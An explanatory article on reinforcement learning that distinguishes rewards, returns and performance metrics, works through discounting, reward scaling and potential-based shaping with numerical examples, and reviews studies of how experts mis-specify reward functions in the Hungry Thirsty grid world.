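# How people interpret reward signals, and how performance metrics relate to the reward an agent is given

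## What are a reward, a return and a performance metric?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that get it as much numerical reward as possible. Its designers only have to write a rule that scores what the agent does, without knowing how to solve the task. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considers this one of the method's main attractions because it lets an agent go beyond what its designers can do, as a computer did in 2016 when it beat the best human player at Go.

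But designers usually judge the finished agent by something other than the reward it collected. They might count the objects a robot arm put in the right place, or the trips a driving program finished without a collision. This kind of score is a performance metric. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward as a training signal, a metric as an evaluation claim, and a constraint as a requirement that designers will not trade away. It lists confusion among these concepts as one of the most common causes of bad research in the field.

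### From one reward to a return

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard formalism in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each discrete time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded run of states and actions. If a task divides into separate runs with a clear end, such as games of chess, each run is called an episode.

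The reward function assigns a reward to each step based on the state, the action and the next state. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It gets +1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto count the reward function as part of the environment, even when a chip inside the robot computes it, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

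What the agent learns to maximise is not any single reward but the return, the sum of rewards over a trajectory. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward, R₂ is the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, an agent that receives +1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

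An exercise in the chapter gives the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. Their plain sum, which is the return when γ = 1, is 12. With γ = 0.5 the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2, and with γ = 0 it is −1. The same rewards can therefore give different returns, depending on γ.

The environment's response and the policy's choice of action usually both involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over these trajectories, each weighted by its probability.

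Another exercise concerns a robot in a maze. It gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while its designer sees no improvement. This is because every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, whether it took twenty steps or two thousand, so escaping faster doesn't increase the return. Either a reward of −1 for every step before the escape or discounting the +1 would give faster escapes a higher return. With discounting at γ = 0.9, an escape on step 10 has a return of about 0.39 and an escape on step 50 has a return of about 0.006.

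### Scores for steps, trajectories and policies

The maze designer had a sensible goal and a reward function that seemed to express it. To say where the two parted, one needs names for scores at different levels. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use a letter for each: R scores a step, G scores a trajectory and J scores a policy. Without discounting, the letters connect like this:

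G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T)

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

The s's and a's are the states and actions of the trajectory τ (tau), T is the index of its last state, π (pi) is the policy, and E is the expected value over the trajectories that the policy produces. Nobody can observe J directly, but designers can get an unbiased estimate by running the policy many times and averaging the values of G. J ranks policies, with higher values being better, and a different J will typically rank them in a different order. If designers use the wrong J, even a flawless learning algorithm will find the policy that is best under the wrong ranking.

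Other fields have the same quantities under other names:

| What gets the score | Letter | In reinforcement learning | In other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step | R | Reward | Cost, in planning and control |
| A trajectory | G | Return | Utility, in utility theory; cost, in planning and control |
| A policy | J | Expected return | Expected utility; cost; fitness, in evolutionary algorithms |

A performance metric can score trajectories without adding up step rewards. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a trajectory metric as a map from trajectories to real numbers, and a policy's performance metric as the expected value of that number. Expected discounted return is the usual choice, but there are many others. For tasks that never end, the paper also requires that the score of the part seen so far not exceed the score of the whole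 trajectory. The score after a thousand steps, for example, is then a lower bound on the full score.

Higher rewards are better, but for some performance metrics lower values are better. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses two such metrics. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, the metric is the mean squared error between the pole's angle and the upright position. For a quadcopter, it is the average distance from the target.

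Comparing reward functions requires a separate metric, because multiplying every reward by ten raises the return tenfold but may leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) trains agents on three different sources of reward, so it evaluates all the agents by task completion, a number from 0 to 1 that the experimenters compute at the end of each episode and withhold from the agent during training.

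In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues use M for the task metric, so G can stand for the return. Each trajectory therefore has two scores: G, which training is meant to increase, and M, which people use to judge the result. M in turn stands in for what the designers want, so there are four things to distinguish: the intended outcome, the performance metric, the reward function and the behaviour that training produces.

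In driving, the intended outcome, the performance metric, the reward function and the learned behaviour can differ widely. The intended outcome is good driving, which Knox and colleagues say may involve progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on cyclists, pedestrians and the climate. The weight given to each differs between stakeholders and between regions. A metric such as the share of trips without a collision measures one part of this outcome. The reward function might add a little for each metre of progress and subtract a lot for each crash. The behaviour is the driving style the algorithm has learned when training stops.

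Any link can fail, and a designer cannot tell which one did from bad behaviour alone. The metric may leave out an effect that matters to people on the pavement, or the reward function may favour a policy that the metric ranks low. The learning algorithm may also fail to find the policy that the reward function favours. For this reason, Booth and colleagues treat the learned policy as the product of a reward function and a "learning context", meaning the algorithm, its settings and the environment.

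### Why designers seldom use the metric as the reward

Making the metric and the reward identical would remove the gap between them, and the textbooks recommend something close to this. Sutton and Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for captures may find a way to take pieces and lose the game. They suggest putting knowledge about good play into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is. Knox and colleagues point out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give almost the same advice in the standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

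Many metrics are hard to learn from as rewards because they are success flags, equal to 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it did not. Such a flag gives a sparse reward, which is zero on most steps and marks only task success. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and if random actions never reach the goal, every trajectory has a return of 0 and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Even a lucky success helps only a little, because the algorithm gets a single number at the end of a long run and must work out which earlier actions contributed to it. This is hard to do for a drive that lasts minutes or hours, with much of its value decided at the end.

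So designers usually write a dense reward, one that gives feedback on most steps. A robot that must reach a door, for example, might get a small reward for each step that brings it closer. Supplementing the rewards that measure the outcome with others that guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best. Roy notes that a reward function has to let the agent learn efficiently and also lead it to behaviour that matches the designers' intentions, and that these two demands often conflict. Sutton and Barto do not always follow their own advice either. Booth and colleagues note that one of the textbook's algorithms, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration.

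A dense reward can match the designer's goal. For the pole on the cart, a designer can give +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise, with discounting. The first reward is dense and the second is sparse, but the agent maximises its return in both cases by keeping the pole up as long as possible. A reward for capturing chess pieces is also dense, but the policy that earns the highest expected return may not be the one that wins most often. The two dense rewards differ in whether the policy with the highest expected return also best achieves the goal.

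### The Hungry Thirsty world

Researchers often study these questions in worlds small enough for a computer to work out the best policy. One such world is Hungry Thirsty. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced it, and Booth and colleagues later adapted it. The rules below are from the adapted version.

The world is a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares with some walls. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only on the food square when the agent is not thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Drinking works only on the water square and removes thirst, but at every step the agent has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty again, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. An episode has 200 steps. The state consists of the agent's square, whether it is hungry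 and whether it is thirsty.

The performance metric is the number of steps without hunger:

M(τ) = the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry

Thirst is not part of the metric and matters only because a thirsty agent cannot eat. Under the best policy, the agent goes to the water and drinks when it is thirsty, and otherwise goes to the food and eats. How well this works depends on which corners hold the food and water, which are between 3 and 9 steps apart on the small grid and between 5 and 16 on the large one. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and for sixteen steps it is about 19%. An agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back, so in the harder layouts it is hungry for much of the episode even under the best policy.

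All the reward functions that Booth and colleagues consider depend only on hunger and thirst and not on location. Four numbers, [a, b, c, d], therefore describe each one completely:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

The sparse reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. It gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, so its undiscounted return over an episode equals the metric. Singh and colleagues called their metric "fitness" and kept it separate from reward. They searched 3,240 reward functions of this form, and the one that led to the highest fitness was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It is dense, and it penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent is not thirsty, which gives the agent a reason to visit the water before it has learned that water helps it eat.

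Suppose an agent spends two steps hungry and thirsty on its way to the water, then drinks, walks three squares to the food and eats. After these seven steps the metric is 1, whatever the reward function. The undiscounted return is 1 under the sparse reward function, [0, 0, 1, 1], and 0.36 under the dense one. If the designer sets the discount factor to 0.9, the return under the sparse function drops to 0.53. Even a reward function that copies the metric exactly can therefore give the agent a training target that differs from the metric.

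The studies differ on how well an agent learns from the sparse reward. Singh and colleagues found that among reward functions that gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, even the best did very poorly. They suggest this was probably because it had no negative rewards. Their agent kept an estimate of future return for each action in each state, and all the estimates began close to zero. A small penalty lowers the estimate for a tried action below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. Booth and colleagues, however, report that learning algorithms can often master the task from [0, 0, 1, 1], though many learn faster and more easily from a shaped reward.

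The set-ups may explain much of the difference. The 2009 agent had one continuous lifetime of 75,000 steps, its moves could fail, and fitness accumulated from the first step, so slow learning greatly reduced its fitness. In the later experiments, agents trained for 2,000 to 5,000 episodes, or between 400,000 and a million steps.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also uses a modified version of Hungry Thirsty, with the same metric, to study how practitioners choose between reward functions. As Booth and colleagues acknowledge, the designers of Hungry Thirsty can simply state the true metric, whereas in many real tasks, such as driving, the metric is itself hard to write down.

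## Why is it hard to tell from reward values what an agent will do?

People struggle to predict what an agent will do from its reward function, even in Hungry Thirsty, where the function is defined by only four numbers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* quotes a practitioner who had to choose between such functions and found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen." One reason is that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over many steps, and this sum also depends on the layout of the world, the length of the episode and the discount factor, which are not in the reward function. Another reason is that reward functions with very different numbers can have exactly the same best policy.

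### The largest reward may not attract the agent

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a short road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move forward or back earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. There is no discounting. If the bicycle starts at the first position and rides straight to the goal, its return is −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

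To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to every forward move before the goal. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so moving forward and back once earns 1, and the bicycle can repeat this indefinitely. Riding straight to the goal has a return of 106, while going back and forth 107 times has a return of 107. The 100 for reaching the goal is by far the largest reward, but the bicycle does better by never collecting it. If the road were one-way, the bicycle would ride straight to the goal under the same rewards.

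Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a similar risk in football, where an agent rewarded for touching the ball might keep touching it and letting go instead of trying to win.

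### The unit of reward is arbitrary

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment's dynamics. A return of 500 under one reward function is therefore no evidence of better behaviour than a return of 5 under another.

Whether −10 is a harsh penalty for a crash depends on the other rewards. If arriving earns 1 and staying parked earns 0, driving is worthwhile only for an agent that arrives more than ten times for every crash. If arriving earns 100, driving is worthwhile even for an agent that crashes on nine trips out of ten, because its expected return is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

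Rescaling is harmless only if it applies to every reward equally. Some learning algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* warns about this with the example of a reward function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the algorithm clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, a policy that arrives on 60% of trips and crashes on the other 40% has an expected return of about −400,000 before clipping and 0.2 after it. Staying parked has a return of 0, so clipping makes the policy that crashes score higher than staying parked, even though the designer's reward function still gives −1,000,000 for a collision.

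Even multiplying every reward by the same positive number can affect training. Booth and colleagues speculate that when an algorithm makes large updates, large rewards may make it less likely to settle on a policy in the time available.

### Adding a constant can change when the agent stops

Suppose a designer adds the same number, c, to the reward for every step. In an endless task with discounting, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. In an undiscounted episode of T steps, it adds cT, which is also the same for every policy if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can influence when the episode ends, a positive c rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative c rewards it for cutting the episode short. Knox shows that, in general, a constant shift preserves the order of policies if all possible trajectories from each state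 have the same length, which is not true of typical tasks that end in success or failure.

Two of Knox's examples differ only by such a constant. In both, an agent on a grid has to reach a goal square, where the episode ends, and there is no discounting. The first reward function gives 1 for a move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The second gives 1 less for every move, so a move towards the goal gets 0 and any other move gets −1.

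If the agent starts four squares from the goal, the direct route has a return of 4 under the first function. Each detour of one step away and one step back adds 1, so a route with ten detours has a return of 14, and the agent gets a higher return by never reaching the goal. Under the second function, the direct route has a return of 0 and the route with ten detours has a return of −10, so the agent goes straight to the goal. Knox still considers the second function misaligned because it depends on the designer knowing which moves lead to the goal, and it would be wrong if the goal moved. He recommends a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, so that the return is the negative of the number of steps taken.

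Shifting every reward by a constant can also make an agent end the episode early. If the designer of the pole-balancing task subtracts 2 from the +1 reward for each step, every step earns −1 and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once.

A reward of zero has no fixed meaning. Its position on the scale is arbitrary in tasks of fixed length and in reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to output rewards. But if the agent can end the task, the position of zero may determine whether it tries to finish.

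### The discount factor can reverse a preference

Knox describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two loops, each two steps long. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. With a discount factor of γ, one trip is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right. The agent therefore always goes left at γ = 0.4, where the right loop is worth 0.8, and always goes right at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 1.8. The choice flips at γ = 0.5, although the rewards stay the same.

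To show how far ahead a discount factor lets an agent look, Knox calculates the time until a reward has lost 90% of its value. For a driving program that acts ten times a second, the results are:

| Discount factor | Time until a reward is worth 10% | Time until it is worth 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 0.999 | about 4 minutes | about 12 minutes |

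Even with a discount factor of 0.99, at ten steps per second a crash penalty of 100 one minute ahead counts for only 100 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24, so an immediate reward of 1 outweighs it.

There are often two discount factors. The first is part of the problem definition and determines the return people use to compare policies. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, and Knox finds that papers using neural networks usually set it to 0.99 or lower. Lowering it makes training more stable but moves the training target further from the task. A reader who knows only the first factor might expect a cautious driver, when the trained agent actually ignores anything more than a minute away. Knox recommends defining tasks that end without discounting, partly because discounting makes the return harder to interpret.

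### One total can hide opposite components

Knox compares two drives under a reward function that gives 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. The first car makes progress for four steps and then crashes, for a return of 3. The second stays parked for all five steps, for a return of 0, so the drive that ends in a crash scores higher. Someone who saw only the return of 3 could not tell whether the car had crashed or had made safe progress for three steps and then stopped.

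Different behaviors can also earn the same reward within a single step. Knox lists the reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator. The function adds up five weighted terms, including +1 for each unit of distance gained along the route and −2 for a change from being fully off the pavement to being fully on it. If speed and the other terms stay the same, a step that gains two units of distance and puts the whole car on the pavement earns 0, the same as a step in which the car stands still.

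Keeping the reward's components separate avoids this loss. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is a vector, with one number for each objective. With a reward like this, a user could see that the first car gained 4 for progress and lost 1 for the crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds these numbers into a single total before the agent learns from them.

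### Reward functions that look different can be equivalent

The bonus for riding forward failed because the bicycle kept it after riding back. Klassen fixes this by subtracting 3 from the reward for each backward move. This is an example of potential-based shaping, a general method that *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced.

The designer first gives every state a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer then adds this to the reward:

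F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the return, take a trajectory of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the added rewards sum to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The two terms with γ²Φ(s₂) also cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a trajectory of T steps with an original return of G, the new return is:

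G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all the states between the first and last cancel out. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last state's term shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, designers can remove that term by giving every end state a potential of zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to a 2017 paper by Grześ. In both cases G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The policy does not choose the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. The policies therefore keep the same ranking, even if the potential is a bad guess.

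On Klassen's road, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A forward move before the goal earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4. The returns for different runs from the first position are:

| Run | Original reward | +3 for forward moves only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back and forward again on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
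| Twenty such detours | 57 | 126 | 66 |

Potential-based shaping adds 9 to every return, so the direct ride remains the best. The goal's nonzero potential doesn't change which ride is best here, because every finished run ends at the goal and there is no discounting. If a run could also end in a ditch on the road, and the designer gave the ditch a potential of 200, riding into the ditch would become the best choice.

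Individual rewards can look alarming even when the shaping is harmless. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that an agent cannot collect shaping rewards by moving in a loop. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent paces between two squares that both have a potential of −10. Shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at every step, for as long as the agent paces. Someone watching the rewards might think the designer meant to encourage pacing. But the discounted sum of these additions, if the agent paces forever, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and an agent that goes straight to an end state with zero potential gets the same 10 in one step.

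This also explains the rule for constants. In an endless task, a constant shift is a special case of potential-based shaping, because giving every state a potential of −10 adds 1 to every step. If the task can end, the end state must have a potential of zero, so the last step has to add 10. A plain constant shift adds only 1 there, so an agent that finishes early misses the other 9.

Potential-based shaping can make a reward function look very different without changing how it ranks policies. In a maze with a reward of −1 for every step and no discounting, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the exit. A step towards the exit then earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. These rewards seem to grade each move, although the original function gave every move the same reward. Halving them gives 0 and −1, the rewards in Knox's second grid example, provided that every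 wrong move takes the agent one square further away. Because this potential equals the best return originally available from each state, an agent that takes a shortest path has a shaped return of 0 from every starting point.

A return can therefore mislead people who compare runs with different starting states. Suppose one run has an original return of 5 and starts from a potential of 0, and another has a return of 4 and starts from a potential of −3. After shaping, their returns are 5 and 7, which reverses their order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that in endless tasks, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve comparisons between two behaviours only if both have the same probability of starting in each state.

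Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or its original rewards, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to keep the best policy, either alone or combined with positive rescaling and constant shifts where these are safe. Other additions may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly proves that if two reward functions give returns that differ by a fixed amount for all trajectories from a given state, one must be a potential-based shaping of the other. Researchers have used these equivalences to build measures of the distance between reward functions.

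Equivalent reward functions can still lead to different behaviour when training stops, because the potential affects how fast the agent learns, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed why for several algorithms that estimate the future return of each action. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates are higher by the potential of each state. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it by adding errors to the initial estimates that the agent has to correct. Knox adds that people often overlook the assumptions behind the guarantee, including that the agent stores a separate estimate for each state, which is impossible in a large task such as driving.

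### One reward function, two behaviours

In a study by Booth and colleagues, one expert wrote a reward function for Hungry Thirsty that gives the agent −0.05 when it is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry or only thirsty, and 1.0 when it is neither. Booth and colleagues found that on the 4 × 4 grid this function leads to the intended behaviour when the food and water are close together, but when they are in opposite corners, the best policy keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty.

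A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why. It compares the average reward per step of two policies over a long run. Under the first, the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking. Under the second, it drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and walks back. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back early. The calculation leaves out discounting and the start and end of the 200-step episode. It assumes that each reward depends on the agent's condition at the end of the step, and that thirst can return with probability 0.1 on every step, even while the agent is drinking.

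An agent that stays at the water is always hungry and is thirsty 10% of the time. It earns 0.5 per step when it isn't thirsty and −0.05 when it is, so it averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.445 per step, wherever the food is.

Suppose first that the commuting agent's food is 3 steps away. The agent has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of getting there without becoming thirsty, and earns 1.5 on the way. It then eats for ten steps on average, earning 1.0 on each of the first nine and 0.5 on the last, when thirst returns, for a total of 9.5. It earns −0.15 walking back and about 0.5 drinking, which brings the whole trip to about 11.3 in 17.1 steps. The other 27% of trips end early and earn about 0.8 in 5.0 steps. Weighted by probability, the average trip earns about 8.5 in 13.8 steps, or 0.61 per step.

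When the food is 9 steps away, only 39% of trips reach it. Those trips earn a reward of about 14.0 in 29.1 steps, while the other 61% earn about 1.9 in 9.7 steps. The average trip earns about 6.6 in 17.2 steps, or 0.38 per step.

| | Staying at the water | Commuting, food 3 steps away | Commuting, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps not thirsty | 90% | 72% | 58% |
| Share of steps not hungry | 0% | 53% | 22% |
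| Average reward per step | 0.445 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Commuting is therefore better than staying in the near layout but worse in the far one. The better choice changes at a distance between 6 and 7 steps. The published rules do not specify whether thirst can return during a drinking step. If it cannot, staying earns 0.5, while commuting earns 0.62 in the near layout and 0.39 in the far one, so the conclusion is the same.

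The table also shows that the expert's four reward values give nearly equal credit for not being hungry and for not being thirsty, while the metric counts only hunger. An agent that stays at the water is almost never thirsty, and in the far layout a commuting agent gives up more time without thirst than it gains without hunger. Under the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1], staying earns nothing and commuting earns 0.53 or 0.22 per step, depending on the layout, so commuting is better in both.

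The agent would stay at the water when the food is far away even if it never got a positive reward while hungry. Every episode has 200 steps, so subtracting 0.5 from all four rewards cannot change the best policy. The result is [−0.55, 0, 0, 0.5], which no longer gives a hungry agent a positive reward for sitting at the water. Staying then earns −0.055 per step, while commuting earns 0.11 in the near layout and −0.12 in the far one.

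A designer who wants to encourage drinking could instead start from the sparse reward and give a potential of 0.5 to every state in which the agent is not thirsty. Without discounting, the agent would gain 0.5 when it quenches its thirst and lose 0.5 when thirst returns. These additions would change an episode's return by at most 0.5, however long the agent stayed at the water. The expert could not have written this function with four numbers, because those numbers set the reward for being in a condition, and this function depends on whether the condition has changed.

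## How well do people read and write reward functions?

The expert whose reward function could keep the agent at the water was one of 30 participants in a study by Booth and colleagues. The participants came from four US research universities, and all had worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one a postdoctoral scholar.

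Each participant had one hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty, where the metric is the number of steps without hunger, and had to train at least three agents. They chose the four reward values, the learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes, and shortly before the end they submitted their best combination of rewards, algorithm and settings. Each received $40, and the ten whose submissions produced the best agents received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 grid.

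A trained agent can do badly because of its algorithm, even with a good reward function, so Booth and colleagues tested the reward functions separately. They used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from the rules of the world, once with the participant's reward function and discount factor and once with the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] and a discount factor of 0.99. They ran both policies for 100 episodes. If the two policies scored the same on the metric, the researchers counted the participant's reward function as valid for that layout.

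| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

More than half of the experts therefore wrote a reward function whose best policy fails in the hardest layouts, although they had only four numbers to choose. Some of them may never have seen one of these layouts, which have food and water in opposite corners. The program drew new corners for each agent, and four of the twelve possible layouts are of this kind, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance, (2/3)³, of seeing none of them. The test also used each participant's own discount factor, and a poorly chosen one could have made good reward values fail.

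Participants didn't need to shape the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one, but 97% of them did. On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. Half of them named a specific fault at least once before changing their function. Others guessed, including one who gave a state "some arbitrary small value". Many also tuned their rewards until they worked well with one algorithm but not others.

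### Grading states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in the transcripts and sorted the 990 summaries into themes to find out how the experts had reasoned. They found that 83% of the participants had ranked the states by how good it is to be in them and set the rewards to match. Only 30% had mentioned rewards adding up or how often the agent would be in each state.

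One participant, P25, thought it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both. P25 also considered it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and wrote this reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this function is to keep drinking indefinitely, even though its numbers look reasonable as grades for the four states.

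The rough method from the previous section shows why. An agent that stays at the water is hungry all the time and thirsty 10% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.17 per step. An agent that commutes to food nine steps away earns 1.0 on most of the steps it spends eating, but it loses 1 on every step of the walk back, when it is both hungry and thirsty, so it averages about −0.09 per step. If the food is three steps away, commuting earns about 0.31, so without discounting the fault appears only when the food is at least about five steps away.

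P25's ranking alone does not cause this. The function [−0.02, 0, −0.01, 1.0] ranks the four states in the same order, but with it the commuter earns about 0.19 per step in the far layout, while the agent at the water earns −0.002. A ranking does not determine how far apart the numbers should be, and the return depends on those gaps and on how long the agent spends in each state. At least nine participants who ranked states did find suitable numbers, since 14 of the 30 participants wrote functions that were valid in the hardest layouts and only five of the 30 did not rank states.

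Thinking about how rewards accumulate did not guarantee success either. Participant P23 warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food." Yet P23's function from the previous section gives a reward of 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues think participants wrote invalid functions mainly because they neglected accumulated reward. Their evidence is what participants said, but some may have thought about accumulation without mentioning it. Their study also had no control group, unlike *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a later study of how people tune rewards. Instructing one group to estimate returns before choosing the numbers would have tested the explanation more directly.

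### Short-sighted feedback from trainers

Booth and colleagues see the same habit in people without technical training, and cite work on agents that learn from a human trainer. In the experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), a person watches the agent and gives it positive or negative feedback. A program learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state and uses its predictions as the reward function.

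Knox and Stone noticed that all earlier systems that learned from human feedback had discounted the future unusually heavily. Designers rarely set the discount factor below 0.9 for an ordinary reward function, but several of these systems had used 0.7 or 0.75. Knox and Stone's own earlier system, TAMER, used 0, so its agent took the action with the highest predicted feedback. One system had a discount factor of 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

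They attribute the success of this short-sightedness to trainers' tendency to give more positive rewards than negative ones. In a task that ends at a goal, this can create a "positive circuit", a loop in which the rewards add up to more than zero. Knox and Stone had already described this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

A trainer creates such a loop by giving the rewards from Knox's first grid example, 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other. The loop traps the agent only if the discount factor, γ, is high enough. For an agent one square from the goal, finishing earns 1, while stepping away and back forever has a return of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.62. Below that, the agent finishes, and at 0 it always takes a step the trainer rewards.

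Knox and Stone's finding is narrower than the summary by Booth and colleagues, who write that trainers adopt a short-sighted strategy. Knox and Stone compared learning objectives for the agent and found that short-sighted ones worked best in tasks with a clear end. When they turned simple tasks into continuing ones, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the reward, far-sighted agents could also learn well from human feedback. Those agents did poorly again when they concentrated their learning on states near their current position. Trainers' feedback can therefore support longer-term learning, but an algorithm that adds up the feedback may find a loop of actions that no trainer intended.

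### Non-experts did about as well with rewards as with goals

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) report a more favourable result in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They compared reward functions with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the task is over, and expected goals to be easier. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 21 of the 30 in the main experiments had never taken a course on AI.

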